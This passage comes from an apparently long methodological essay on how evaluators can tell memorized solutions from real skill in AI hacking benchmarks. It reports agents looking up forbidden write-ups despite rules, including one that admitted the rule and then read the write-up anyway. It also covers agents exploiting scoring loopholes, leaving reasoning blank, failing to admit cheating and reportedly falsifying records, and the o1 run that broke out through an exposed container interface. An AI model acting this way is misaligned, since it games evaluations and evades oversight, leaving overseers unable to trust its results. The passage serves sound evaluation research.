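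In the Dreadnode study, rules in the prompt cut the share of successes that involved cheating from 37.1% without a rule to 14.7% with the ordinary rule and 5.9% with the strictest. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators may have already used such rules, which would help explain their lower rates. That cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI says its prompts had not told agents to avoid looking up *Cybench* flags or walkthroughs.

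Most of the models in CAISI's review were older, and the only two that successfully looked up solutions were among the newest. However, neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found that more capable models cheated more. AISI thinks that the way developers train a model has a large influence on cheating.

The same challenge can give different results in different set-ups. All six models that Milner and colleagues tested recovered the flag of "robust_cbc" because the environment exposed it. In the Dreadnode study, 65 attempts at the challenge produced only six successes, all involving cheating, so the flag was probably harder to find there. An evaluator therefore can't borrow a rate of lookup or exposure from another study, because the rate applies to that study's particular combination of model, tools, prompt and environment.

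### Excluding lookup before comparing routes

An agent that looks up a write-up can match it perfectly even if the write-up was never in the model's training data. In one of the Dreadnode runs, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted "locktalk", a 2024 web challenge in which a filter blocks a page the solver needs. The agent tried for more than 200 messages to get around the filter and failed. It then searched for the challenge by name, read a write-up that described a small change to the web address, adapted the method and solved the challenge.

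Comparing the successful steps with that write-up would show a close match, which could suggest memorization. The full trace suggests otherwise, because a model that remembered the trick would probably have tried it at some point during those 200 messages.

An agent that is reading and following a write-up will match it whether or not the model trained on it, so the likelihood ratio for training contamination in the earlier calculation is close to 1. This is true even for the unforced details that would otherwise be the best evidence. In the "diffecient" challenge, Qwen 3.6 Plus needed two different inputs with the same hash. It spent about 145 messages looking for such a pair and eventually copied the exact pair from a write-up. If the agent had been offline, using the same pair could have been good evidence of recall, though the model might have known the pair from the published research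 it comes from.

The evaluator should therefore look for the first moment at which the agent could have seen any part of a solution. A route comparison can still use the steps before that moment, but it should leave out any later step that agrees with the solution. An agent can see part of a solution without opening a write-up. In the "locktalk" run, the search results included a line in which one player described the trick. Kouremetis and colleagues do not count it as cheating if an agent searches for a general technique, gets a write-up among the results and never opens it. That is fair to the agent, but the excerpt on the results page could still influence its route.

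Blocking the web avoids most of this work, but some tasks need web access. CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. It decided to allow package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. Even package installation can leak answers. In the NYU challenge "1nsayne", Lee and colleagues' agent installed the test set's Python package, which contained the flags for every challenge, and read the flag it needed.

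A rule against cheating is easier to implement than a block but less reliable. Eight of the 22 models in the Dreadnode study still succeeded by cheating in some runs under the strictest prompt. In one of these runs, the Qwen agent working on "diffecient" acknowledged that it should not read the write-up, carried on for another 80 messages and then read it.

On average, models solved more tasks cleanly with a rule than without one. They solved 26.1% cleanly without a rule, 36.0% with the ordinary rule and 34.4% with the strictest. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean solves and 11 cheated ones without a rule, and 20 clean solves with the ordinary rule. Looking up a solution is therefore poor evidence that the agent needed it. But "clean" means only that the auditors found no forbidden search or probing. An agent that can't search may instead rely on its memory of the write-up, and that run would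 also count as clean.

Lee and colleagues tried to rule out memory by instructing D-CIPHER, run without the search tool, not to use anything it had learned about the challenge in training. Its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%, which they take as a sign that much of its success came from contamination. But if the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The instruction may also have reduced the agent's use of general knowledge, and a model may be unable to distinguish recalled answers from those it has worked out.

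### How far an evaluator can trust an audit

The model judge in the Dreadnode study worked well on short traces but missed signs of cheating in traces of more than 100 messages, and the average trace had about 111. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a program that searched every trace for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a contest in a search query. The judge was rerun on each case in which the program had found something new, and a person resolved the remaining cases.

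Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had similar results with automated scanners on tests of coding, research and security. The scanners found real flaws that people would have been unlikely to notice, but they missed others, and their performance varied widely between tests and between models. One scanner looks for any access to the answer and puts exposed files, online solutions and apparent memorization into a single category, so an evaluator interested in memorization would have to separate the cases afterwards.

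Two judges may agree because both made the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH (2026)*, a test of whether agents take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small sample of mostly difficult cases. Where the judges agreed and the human label was clear, their verdict matched the label in only 18 of 23 cases. The match would presumably be better on ordinary runs, but evaluators most need a judge for the difficult ones.

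The agent's written reasoning is often missing, which makes recall especially hard to detect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 runs by nine models on private CTF tasks in 2025. Two of the models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to high. Another left more than 75% of its comments to the user empty. In AISI's later study of cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder. An auditor can still see a forbidden search in the agent's actions, but recalling a route involves no separate action, so missing reasoning may remove the only sign of it.

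Asking the agent afterwards is no substitute for auditing its trace. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. An agent may be even less reliable in reporting whether it used memorized material, since it might be unable to identify where an idea came from.

Agents may also try to falsify the records these audits rely on, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in its inquiry into an attack on Hugging Face. A separate log of network traffic would be harder for an agent to alter than its own transcript. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends that auditors have access to every search query, the addresses it returned and the pages the agent visited.

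An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator has to check before concluding that fewer than 5% have a given flaw. If a scanner catches half of the flawed runs and 5% of all runs are flawed, the chance that it flags none of *n* runs is:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)ⁿ

This falls to about 5% when *n* is 120. For human reviewers who catch 80% of the flawed runs, 75 runs are enough. The same formula applies to recalled routes, but an audit that checks only where the flag came from catches almost none of them. If it catches none, the chance of a clean result is 100% for any number of runs, so even thousands of clean traces would not show that recalled routes are rare.

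## Changing the challenge or removing its published solution

Changing the challenge might reveal that an agent recalled its route from a published solution, even when an audit of the trace would miss this. If an evaluator moves a weakness from one page of a website to another, an agent that studies the site should still find it, while an agent that relies on that solution may go to the old page first.

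The same agent can attempt both the original and the changed version, so the original serves as a baseline. The comparison is fair only if the change affects little besides the use of memory, because a version that is harder to read or attack will also lower the scores of agents that have memorized nothing.

| What the evaluator changes | What a memorizing agent loses | What it can still use | Other reasons for a lower score |
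|---|---|---|---|
| Names, descriptions or layout of the code | Cues for recognising the challenge | The remembered strategy | The code is harder to read |
| The documented route, by closing it | The remembered steps | General techniques and knowledge of the rest of the machine | The other route is harder |
| The write-up, by using challenges that have none | Everything specific to the target | General techniques | The challenges are different |

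### Changing how the challenge looks

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) present Evolve-CTF, a program that rewrites a Python challenge without changing what it does. They used it to make 23 altered versions of each of 16 challenges, two from *Cybench* and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and confirmed with a known solution that the altered versions were still solvable. Thirteen configurations of nine models then each attempted every version, including the originals, five times, for 24,960 runs in total.

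Some versions rename the variables, functions and classes. Others add misleading comments, or extra loops, conditions or functions that do not affect the result. The combined version has all four kinds of insertion. The most heavily altered versions go through PyObfuscator, which renames everything, encrypts the text and compresses the code. Each success rate in the table covers 1,040 runs.

| Version | Success rate |
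|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Extra conditions | 95.1% |
| Extra functions | 94.3% |
| Extra loops | 88.5% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% |
| New names and combined insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation alone | 28.4% |

The models clearly did not depend on familiar variable names. The token limit seems to be a simpler explanation for the much lower scores further down the table than heavier changes disrupting the models' memories. Models made almost twice as many tool calls on the combined version as on the original, and 97.9% of all failures came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens. Only 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags.

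Two runs by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated challenge show how this happens. In both, the model recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the model then solved the challenge. The other had a syntax error, and the model used much of its budget before it got a working version. It could have failed this way whether or not it had seen a write-up.

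The high scores on renamed code do not rule out memorization either, because the exploit strategy stays the same in every version. The *Cybench* challenge "Dynastic" encrypts a message by shifting each letter according to its position. A model that remembers to reverse the shift can still do so after the names change. A memorized flag would presumably work too, since the altered program behaves like the original. Three of the InterCode challenges require little more than running the supplied program, so models solved nearly every version of them without needing to understand or remember the code.

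To separate memory from difficulty, an evaluator could make the same changes to unpublished challenges:

effect of familiarity = fall in success on documented challenges − fall in success on unpublished challenges

Suppose the combined insertions lower success from 98% to 64% on documented challenges and from 98% to 66% on unpublished ones. The two declines differ by only 2 percentage points, so harder code explains nearly all of the decline on documented challenges. If success on the unpublished challenges fell only to 85%, the declines would differ by 21 points, and familiarity with the original code would be a plausible explanation for the difference. A remembered strategy could still go undetected, because it would help with both versions of a documented challenge.

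Benkraouda and colleagues only renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, which should hardly affect difficulty, and left the programs unchanged. They then reran three models, each on challenges it had already solved. Success rates fell by at most 5 percentage points on picoCTF and by more on NYU CTF Bench.

| Model | Fall after renaming (points) | Fall after paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|
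| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the flag-recall test. The models recalled more of the picoCTF flags, so if a familiar name helped them remember the answer, renaming should have hurt their performance more on picoCTF.

A likelier explanation for at least part of the decline is that the models do not solve hard challenges every time. Benkraouda and colleagues ran each version once and included only challenges that the model had solved the first time, so its score could only stay the same or fall. Kouremetis and colleagues compared runs of the same task under different prompts, excluding any with cheating, and found that the outcome changed 18.9% of the time. If models solved about 40% of those tasks and the changes went equally in both directions, nearly a quarter of the successes would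 have become failures. GPT-5's declines are not much larger, and they appear, from the percentages, to represent only five or six of 20 challenges. Rerunning the unchanged challenges as well would show how much of the decline comes from the new names and descriptions.

### Closing the documented route

A change that makes the remembered solution wrong is a more direct test of memory. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tried this with defensive work, where agents repair vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They began with SEC-bench, a set of 300 tasks based on public vulnerabilities, and measured how closely each agent's repair resembled the original developers':

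DiffBLEU = 0.3 × code overlap + 0.3 × overlap weighted towards keywords + 0.2 × match in syntax + 0.2 × match in data flow

Shen and colleagues treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization. On average, 25% of the agents' repairs scored that high, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the code around the vulnerability and had no tools. They suggest that the additional context helps a model remember the repair. But it could also help the model work out the correct one, and some vulnerabilities have few possible correct repairs. In their main example, the agent added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers, which a competent programmer might also do.

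They then moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that the original repair no longer fitted. The share of repairs they classed as memorized fell to nearly zero. This drop is weak evidence that memory had been important before, because even an agent that remembered the original repair would have had to write a different one.

The success rates are more informative. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the reported crash in 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks. The two sets contain different tasks. Stopping one crash is also a weak test of a repair, since only 59.2% of the agent's PatchBench repairs passed all the security and behaviour checks. But the agent could evidently stop the reported crash without a ready-made repair to remember.

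No published study appears to have run an equivalent test on CTF challenges or practice machines by closing the documented route and leaving another open. An evaluator could do this with Falafel, for example, where the unusual form of the admin's leaked password hash is the clue to the login trick. The evaluator could change the weakness, the clue, or both.

| Version of Falafel | An agent working from the target | An agent following a remembered route |
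|---|---|---|
| Original | Extracts the hash, notices its form and tries the trick | Takes the same steps or skips to the trick |
| The site compares hashes strictly, but the admin's hash keeps its form | Tries the trick, then looks elsewhere | Tries the trick and may persist with it |
| The admin has a new password with an ordinary-looking hash | Has no particular reason to try the trick | May try it anyway |
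| The form no longer leaks hashes, but the trick still works | Is unlikely to think of the trick | May log in as admin immediately |

The version with strict comparison may be the least useful, though it is the most obvious one to build. The clue is still there, so any good agent should try the trick, and the evaluator can only compare how long agents persist after it fails. Agents can also persist for reasons other than memorization. For example, PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack the admin's hash, which the write-ups don't recommend.

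The two versions without the clue provide better evidence, because the agent has to supply an idea that is no longer in the target. In the last version, the evaluator would also have to remove the hint about the trick from the second user's account. Even then, some agents may routinely try well-known passwords of this kind on any site written in PHP, as Falafel is, so the evaluator could check for this habit on an unpublished PHP site. If the agent tried the published password in 12 of 20 runs on the altered Falafel but in only 1 of 20 on the unpublished site, a general habit would be a poor explanation.

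An agent that changes its approach may still remember the original challenge. It could recall the trick, notice that the new hash looks ordinary and drop the idea. The evaluator should therefore record what the agent tries first, before it changes course because of what it finds on the target.

Each altered copy also needs a second way in, or even an agent that reasons well will find nothing. Having a second route makes success rates hard to interpret. On the invented machine with two routes, the agent that had never seen the write-up succeeded in 37.5% of its attempts overall. If the evaluator closes route A and the agent always switches to B, its success rate falls to 15%, even though it had nothing to remember. The routes the agent tries are better evidence of memorization than its success rate.

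The evaluator must also check that the documented route is closed. *VAST* (2026), which describes a system for building vulnerable test environments, offers a good procedure. Its validator runs a scripted attack on the vulnerable version, then confirms that the same attack fails after a patch and that ordinary use still works. It repeats the attack check three times, resetting the server each time. Likewise, a script of the documented route should succeed on the original machine and fail on the altered copy, while a script of the other route should succeed on both.

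A copy of the challenge with no way in would be a useful control, because an agent that reported entering it by the published route would be describing something it could not have observed there. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) included a similar test, in which an agent examined updates to Linux software and tried to work out which vulnerability each had fixed. Five of the updates contained no security fix. Two of these left the program identical, but the other three changed between 20 and 727 functions, enough to support a false explanation. The agent answered "unknown" all five times and did not invent a vulnerability based on the software's name.

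### Using challenges that have no write-up

Live contests avoid the problem of published solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five contests in 2025 and compared the results with those on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They combined three models with two agent frameworks: EnIGMA, which gives a single agent interactive tools, and D-CIPHER without its search tool. Each combination had up to three attempts at a challenge, at about $3 per attempt.

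All the agents shared one team account. A program between them and the contest server forwarded only the first correct flag for each problem, so the team earned points for each problem only once. It also hid each agent's successes from the others, so every agent had to solve the problem itself.

| Model | Framework | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
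| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the older problems, with averages of 14.4% on those and 6.3% on the newer ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can solve. The gap still matters because all three models had training cutoffs after the NYU contests and could have learned from the contests' write-ups.

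Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate contamination from difficulty. CTFtime's contest weights suggest that the two sets were broadly comparable in difficulty, but each weight applies to a whole contest and is little guide to individual problems. Lee and colleagues also lacked access to the models' training data. They therefore treat contamination as a possible cause of the gap and do not estimate how much of the gap is due to memorization.

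The live runs could be more useful for comparing routes than for comparing scores. The percentages imply 176 live problems and 66 successes across the six combinations. An evaluator could wait for the contest teams to publish their write-ups, then check how many of the 66 successes followed a documented route. The agents could not have learned these routes from the write-ups, which did not exist during the runs, so the share of matches would provide a measured baseline for the probability calculation. Lee and colleagues report success rates but not this comparison.

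It takes less work to use documented challenges and tell the agent to ignore what it remembers, as Lee and colleagues did with D-CIPHER. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.8% to 10.0%. As noted earlier, the combined fall from 13.6% to 9.7% could be due to chance.

The instruction is also ambiguous. It begins, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." Lee and colleagues meant to rule out remembered solutions while allowing ordinary security knowledge. But a model could read "any pre-trained knowledge" as everything it learned in training, and might then avoid a standard technique that it would have used on a completely new challenge.

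*ExploitBench* (2026) shows how much legitimate work depends on knowledge from training. Agents in the test had to exploit published bugs in V8, Google's engine for running JavaScript. In the reliable runs, they read the code that fixed the bug, identified what had been wrong and built an attack using techniques they knew from training. They did not reproduce a known exploit word for word. The paper does not claim to rule out memorization in every case, but it compares this use of known techniques to how a human researcher works. An agent that strictly obeyed a ban on trained knowledge could not use those techniques.

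Kouremetis and colleagues' rules against cheating did not restrict what the agent could remember, and clean solves went up. This fits the idea that Lee and colleagues' instruction suppressed useful knowledge. However, Kouremetis and colleagues' agents had web search, so clean solves could instead have increased because the agents spent less time looking for answers.

Lee and colleagues could test their instruction on live problems, where the agents have no write-up to remember. If success fell there too, the instruction must be suppressing something other than recalled solutions. But D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 solved only about nine live problems, so a 29% fall would be only two or three problems. Detecting such a small difference would take many more problems or a more capable agent.

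### Training a model on half of the write-ups

The best way to measure the effect of a write-up is to choose at random which machines have a write-up in the training data. Suppose an evaluator builds 20 new machines, each with two workable routes, and arranges them in ten pairs of similar difficulty. For each machine, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose a route and writes up that one. Without the coin toss, the documented route would tend to be the easier one.

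The evaluator then trains two copies of the same model. For each pair of machines, another coin toss decides which machine's write-up goes into the first copy's training data, and the other write-up goes into the second copy's. Each copy therefore trains on ten write-ups, so both have a similar chance to learn general techniques. Each copy attempts all 20 machines 20 times without web access, for a total of 800 runs.

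Every machine now has one copy that trained on its write-up and one that did not. For each machine, the evaluator calculates:

effect of the write-up = share of runs that first try the documented route, with training − the same share, without training

If the copies trained on a machine's write-up try the documented route first in 80% of runs and the other copies do so in 50%, training on the write-up raises the rate by an average of 30 percentage points. Dividing 80% by 50% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, based on measured probabilities rather than the invented ones used earlier. This ratio is evidence about whether a model trained on the write-up, and a model that did may still not have recalled it in a particular run. Counting the first route in every run, including failures, avoids the selection effect described earlier.

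The coin tosses let the evaluator test whether the effect could be due to chance. Ten tosses can assign the write-ups in 1,024 ways. If training on a particular write-up made no difference, the observed routes would have been equally likely under every assignment. The evaluator recalculates the average effect for each one. If only 20 assignments give an effect at least as large as the real one, in either direction, the probability of getting such an effect by chance is about 2%. The test relies on ten pairs, not 800 independent results, so adding machines would usually help more than adding runs.

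The machines in a pair should ideally be similar in difficulty but have different weaknesses. If they share a weakness, a write-up for one will teach the model how to attack the other, and the measured effect will be too small. The machines don't need to be close copies, because the design compares two versions of the model on the same machine.

The evaluator could use the same runs to test other signs of memorization. One test would compare the entropy of the routes taken by agents with and without training on the write-ups. Another would put a randomly chosen account name in each write-up and count how often it reappears in the runs. The evaluator could also alter copies of the machines to close the documented route, then check whether training on the write-up makes an agent keep trying that route.

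Because the evaluator knows what each copy trained on, the experiment could also measure how well the detection methods work. An auditor who sees only the traces could try to identify which runs came from copies trained on the write-up. The evaluator could then count how many of those runs the auditor caught and how many runs by the other copies the auditor wrongly flagged.

The result might not carry over directly to commercial models, because training a finished model on ten write-ups is different from including each of them once in an enormous training set. The evaluator could vary how often each write-up appears, since Sela's tests on small models gave very different results for one appearance and ten. Outsiders would need a model they can train themselves, while the developer of a commercial model could run the experiment during its original training.

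### Mistakes that can produce a false result

Even a well-designed comparison can fail because of an unnoticed programming error. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of error they found in their own work. They had altered questions from five safety tests to see whether the scores of two small language models changed when they should. None of the tests involved hacking, but each error has a close equivalent in a route comparison.

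| Error | What happened in the safety tests | Equivalent in a route comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The change has no effect | On two tests, new answer labels never reached the text that the program scored | The evaluator edits the source code, but the agent attacks an old copy of the machine |
| The program cannot read the answer | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on one test and counted the rest as wrong | New names prevent a labelling program from recognising a documented step |
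| The score measures the wrong thing | A score of 99% looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | A program gives credit for using the published password even though the login failed |
| The analysis breaks up matched results | It treated the original and altered questions as unrelated when estimating uncertainty | The analysis ignores which altered machine came from which original |
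| The result has two meanings | No change could mean that the test was broken or that the model was fair | Equal success after renaming could come from reasoning or from a remembered strategy |

The first error is easy to miss if you check the wrong output. When Li and colleagues inspected the text produced by an older part of their software, the labels seemed to have changed in nearly every question. But the newer scoring program assembled its own text, in which no labels had changed. A route comparison also needs a check of the running machine, because the source code may not match what the agent attacks.

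Repairs can introduce errors too. While fixing another problem, Li and colleagues wrote a scoring program that checked only the model's 50 most probable next tokens. For most questions on one test, neither possible answer was among them, so the program returned a default answer. As a result, changes in format and wording appeared to have exactly zero effect. In a test for memorization, an evaluator could easily mistake this result for evidence that the agent was reasoning.

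Li and colleagues propose six checks before relying on such an audit, including whether the changes reach the scored text, whether the model does better than chance on the original questions, and whether the uncertainty estimate keeps matched results together. None of their ten combinations of model and test qualified as confirmed evidence, partly because the team had not fully implemented two of the checks. The study covered only two models and five tests, so it shows that these errors occur but not how common they are.

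They also recommend publishing a record of every error found, its effect on the reported numbers, and whether a repair caused it. For a route comparison, that record could include the scripted attacks on both versions of each machine, so other researchers can confirm which routes were open when the agent ran.

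## Undocumented routes as evidence against memorization

An agent sometimes reaches the flag by a route that no known write-up describes. On the invented machine with two routes, success by the unpublished route lowered the odds of recall by a factor of 10, while success by the published route barely raised them. Real cases are harder to interpret because a route can be new in several senses, and an agent can also depart from the write-up by exploiting a fault in the test.

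### Three kinds of novelty

| What is new | What this rules out | What the agent may still have remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the commands | Copying a write-up word for word | The whole route |
| The weakness, though it is of a known type | Taking the whole attack from the known write-ups | The target's layout and passwords, or another published weakness in the same software |
| The weakness, which nobody had reported | Recalling that weakness | The target's layout, general techniques and similar bugs elsewhere |

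Commands that differ from a published solution are very weak evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the technique would probably write its own commands anyway. PentestGPT v2 and 0x4rt3mis may have used different passwords on Falafel, but both exploited the same loose comparison.

A new technique for exploiting a known weakness is stronger evidence against memorization. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview attacked an old bug in Google's V8 engine as part of ExploitBench. The public exploits for this bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, nobody had published anything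 on the technique. Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to have recalled the plan, but it could have known the older exploits and improved on them.

An agent that exploits a different weakness from the one in the published solution provides stronger evidence against memorization, provided that the other weakness has no published write-up of its own. CVE-Bench tests agents by having them attack web applications through published vulnerabilities, each with an entry in the public CVE catalogue. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, mentions that one application, LoLLMS, had several such vulnerabilities in the same version. The benchmark's developers restricted parts of the application so that the vulnerabilities were not all open at once. Without that change, an agent could have ignored the vulnerability in its task and recalled an attack on another.

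The strongest evidence against memorization is a model finding a weakness that nobody had reported. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that a model cannot have learned about such a bug from its training data, so finding it must be a genuine discovery. They turned to unreported bugs because tests on known ones make it hard to tell new ability from memory. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A missing check had seemed harmless, but together with an arithmetic overflow it let an attacker crash the machine over the network. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have looked the flaw up either.

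The argument is convincing for the bug itself, because if someone had described it publicly, the OpenBSD developers would probably have heard of it and fixed it. The model may still have remembered similar bugs in other programs, but drawing on such knowledge is part of expertise.

Whether the target is up to date therefore matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview hijacked the execution of ten fully patched programs, which should have contained none of the bugs their developers had already fixed. Practice machines and test sets, by contrast, usually use old software, and anyone can read about the bugs that later versions fixed.

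### Unintended routes and undocumented routes

An undocumented route may still be the intended one, and an unintended route may be well documented.

| | In a write-up | In no write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Most old challenges | A new challenge that nobody has written about yet |
| Unintended | A player's published shortcut | A shortcut that the agent may have found itself |

Evaluators who look for cheating mostly care whether a route was intended. UK AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that leads to a shortcut or solution the task should not permit. An agent could cheat in this sense by using a trick it remembered from a forum. Another agent might find an unplanned weakness in the target without breaking any rule.

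OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. It describes one solution that appears to be both unintended and undocumented. The challenge was supposed to require an advanced Python technique, but the model solved it with a simple one, and the public solution guides showed only the advanced technique. This is reasonable evidence against recall, since a model that remembered the guides would already have had a working solution.

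The card does not say how many guides OpenAI checked and mentions this check for only one challenge. Players could have published some of the other shortcuts, even though the organisers hadn't thought of them.

### How to check that a route is undocumented

No search can cover everything that people have published, so an evaluator should say what the search did cover. A workable procedure has four steps:

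1. Collect write-ups, videos, forum posts and code repositories published up to the model's training cutoff. If the target runs real software, add security advisories, bug reports and fixes. If the agent had web access, continue to the date of the run.
2. Compare the route with each source at a stated level of detail, such as technique and target.
3. Replay the route on a fresh copy of the machine.
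4. Report where, when and in which languages the search took place, and how many sources it found.

Training cutoffs are inexact, so searching a few months past the official date is safer. Later write-ups can't have been in the training data, but they are also worth reading because they may mention that players had been discussing a shortcut for years.

A model can make the first comparisons. CAISI deliberately began with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as every success that differed from the expected solution, because people could discard the false alarms later. The same approach would produce a list of possible undocumented routes, which someone would then have to compare with the other sources.

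Replaying the route on a clean machine can expose help that the agent should not have had, because a route that depends on leftovers from an earlier run will fail there. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *STRIATUM-CTF*, had to restart one of their tests because the agent had opened notes from a previous run. The evaluator can also replay the attack on a copy with the documented weakness repaired. An attack that still works does not depend on that weakness. If it fails, the evaluator needs to check whether the repair broke something else that the attack used.

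Two people searching separately can estimate how much they have missed:

estimated number of sources = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose the first person finds 12 sources, the second finds 10, and eight are the same. The second person has found two thirds of the first person's sources. If they have also found two thirds of all sources, the total is 15. Together the two have found 14, so about one is missing. This estimate will usually be too low, because people who use the same search engines tend to miss the same sources. It also doesn't account for deleted pages or private chats that neither person could find.

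Even a small chance of a missed source weakens the evidence considerably. On the invented machine, a recalling agent takes the unpublished route B in 2% of its successes and an unexposed agent takes it in 20%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the training data contained a write-up of B that the search missed, and that an agent that remembers both write-ups uses B half the time. The recalling agent's probability of using B rises to:

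0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

A success by B then counts against recall by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

### Loopholes that several models found

An agent can succeed by an unintended route without showing the skill the task was meant to test. On CVE-Bench, the agent has to cause a particular effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. CAISI found that several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, had caused the effect without using the specified vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

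In that run, GPT-4o flooded the server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability, so it did not copy an exploit for that vulnerability. But flooding a server takes little skill, and the success does not show whether the model could have written an exploit or remembered one. CAISI's earlier prompt also did not require agents to use the specified vulnerability. The new prompt does, and generic flooding now counts as a failure.

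In several of the 15 tasks covered by CAISI's results, more than one model found the same loophole. The models came from different developers, so they most likely took the same shortcut because the task made it easy.

Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own tests. One task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server, which involved setting up a malicious website. An agent based on GPT-4o succeeded consistently, which was suspicious for such a complex task. It had contacted the server directly over the test's internal network instead of through the application. When the developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, success rates on the three affected tasks fell by up to 10%.

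In nine other tasks, the scoring program gave credit if a certain database command appeared in the logs, even if the database never executed it. When Zhu and colleagues required data from the database instead, success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

Milner and colleagues provide broader evidence that the challenge shapes the route. They sorted runs by whether the agent moved steadily through the phases of an attack, backtracked or made no net progress. They then measured how closely this pattern was associated with other features of the run, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.08 for the model, 0.26 for the category of challenge and 0.29 for the test set. The pattern of progress depended much more on the task than on the model, although it does not describe the complete route.

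Agents can also converge on bugs that nobody has reported. When Carlini and colleagues searched software for new bugs, they assigned each agent a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Memory of a write-up cannot explain such repetition. Several models may likewise take a documented route because it is easy to find, or because they share habits learned from much of the same public material.

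A loophole that was once undocumented may later be described publicly. Zhu and colleagues have published a description of loopholes in CVE-Bench, so a newer model that exploits one of them on an old copy of the benchmark could be recalling that description.

### A fault in the test system

The *o1 system card* also describes a run in which the agent got the flag from OpenAI's test system. An early version of o1-preview was supposed to attack a program in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine, but a bug kept the container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it scanned the network and found that someone had left the control interface for the containers open by mistake.

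The model used the interface to list the containers and briefly tried to find out why its target would not start. It then launched a new copy with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

No write-up of the challenge could have described this route, because it relied on a mistake in OpenAI's own set-up. We still can't tell from this run whether the model remembered the challenge, because the model never got a chance to attack the program. The run does show that the model could troubleshoot an unfamiliar system and use what it found. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but also saw it as a case of an agent gathering more resources when its original goal proved impossible.

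Milner and colleagues' examples of a recalled flag and a looked-up one also came from runs in which the agent could not reach its target. An agent that succeeded in such a run must have got the flag without the intended attack, so these runs provide little evidence of how agents choose between a documented route and an alternative.

### Weaknesses other than the one supplied

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger collection of alternative routes. It gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent received a description and an input that triggered the bug, and had to turn these into an attack that ran code without permission. The test generated a new flag each time, so no agent could have memorized it. A model judge decided whether the attack had used the supplied vulnerability.

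| Model | Flags captured | With the supplied vulnerability | By another path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

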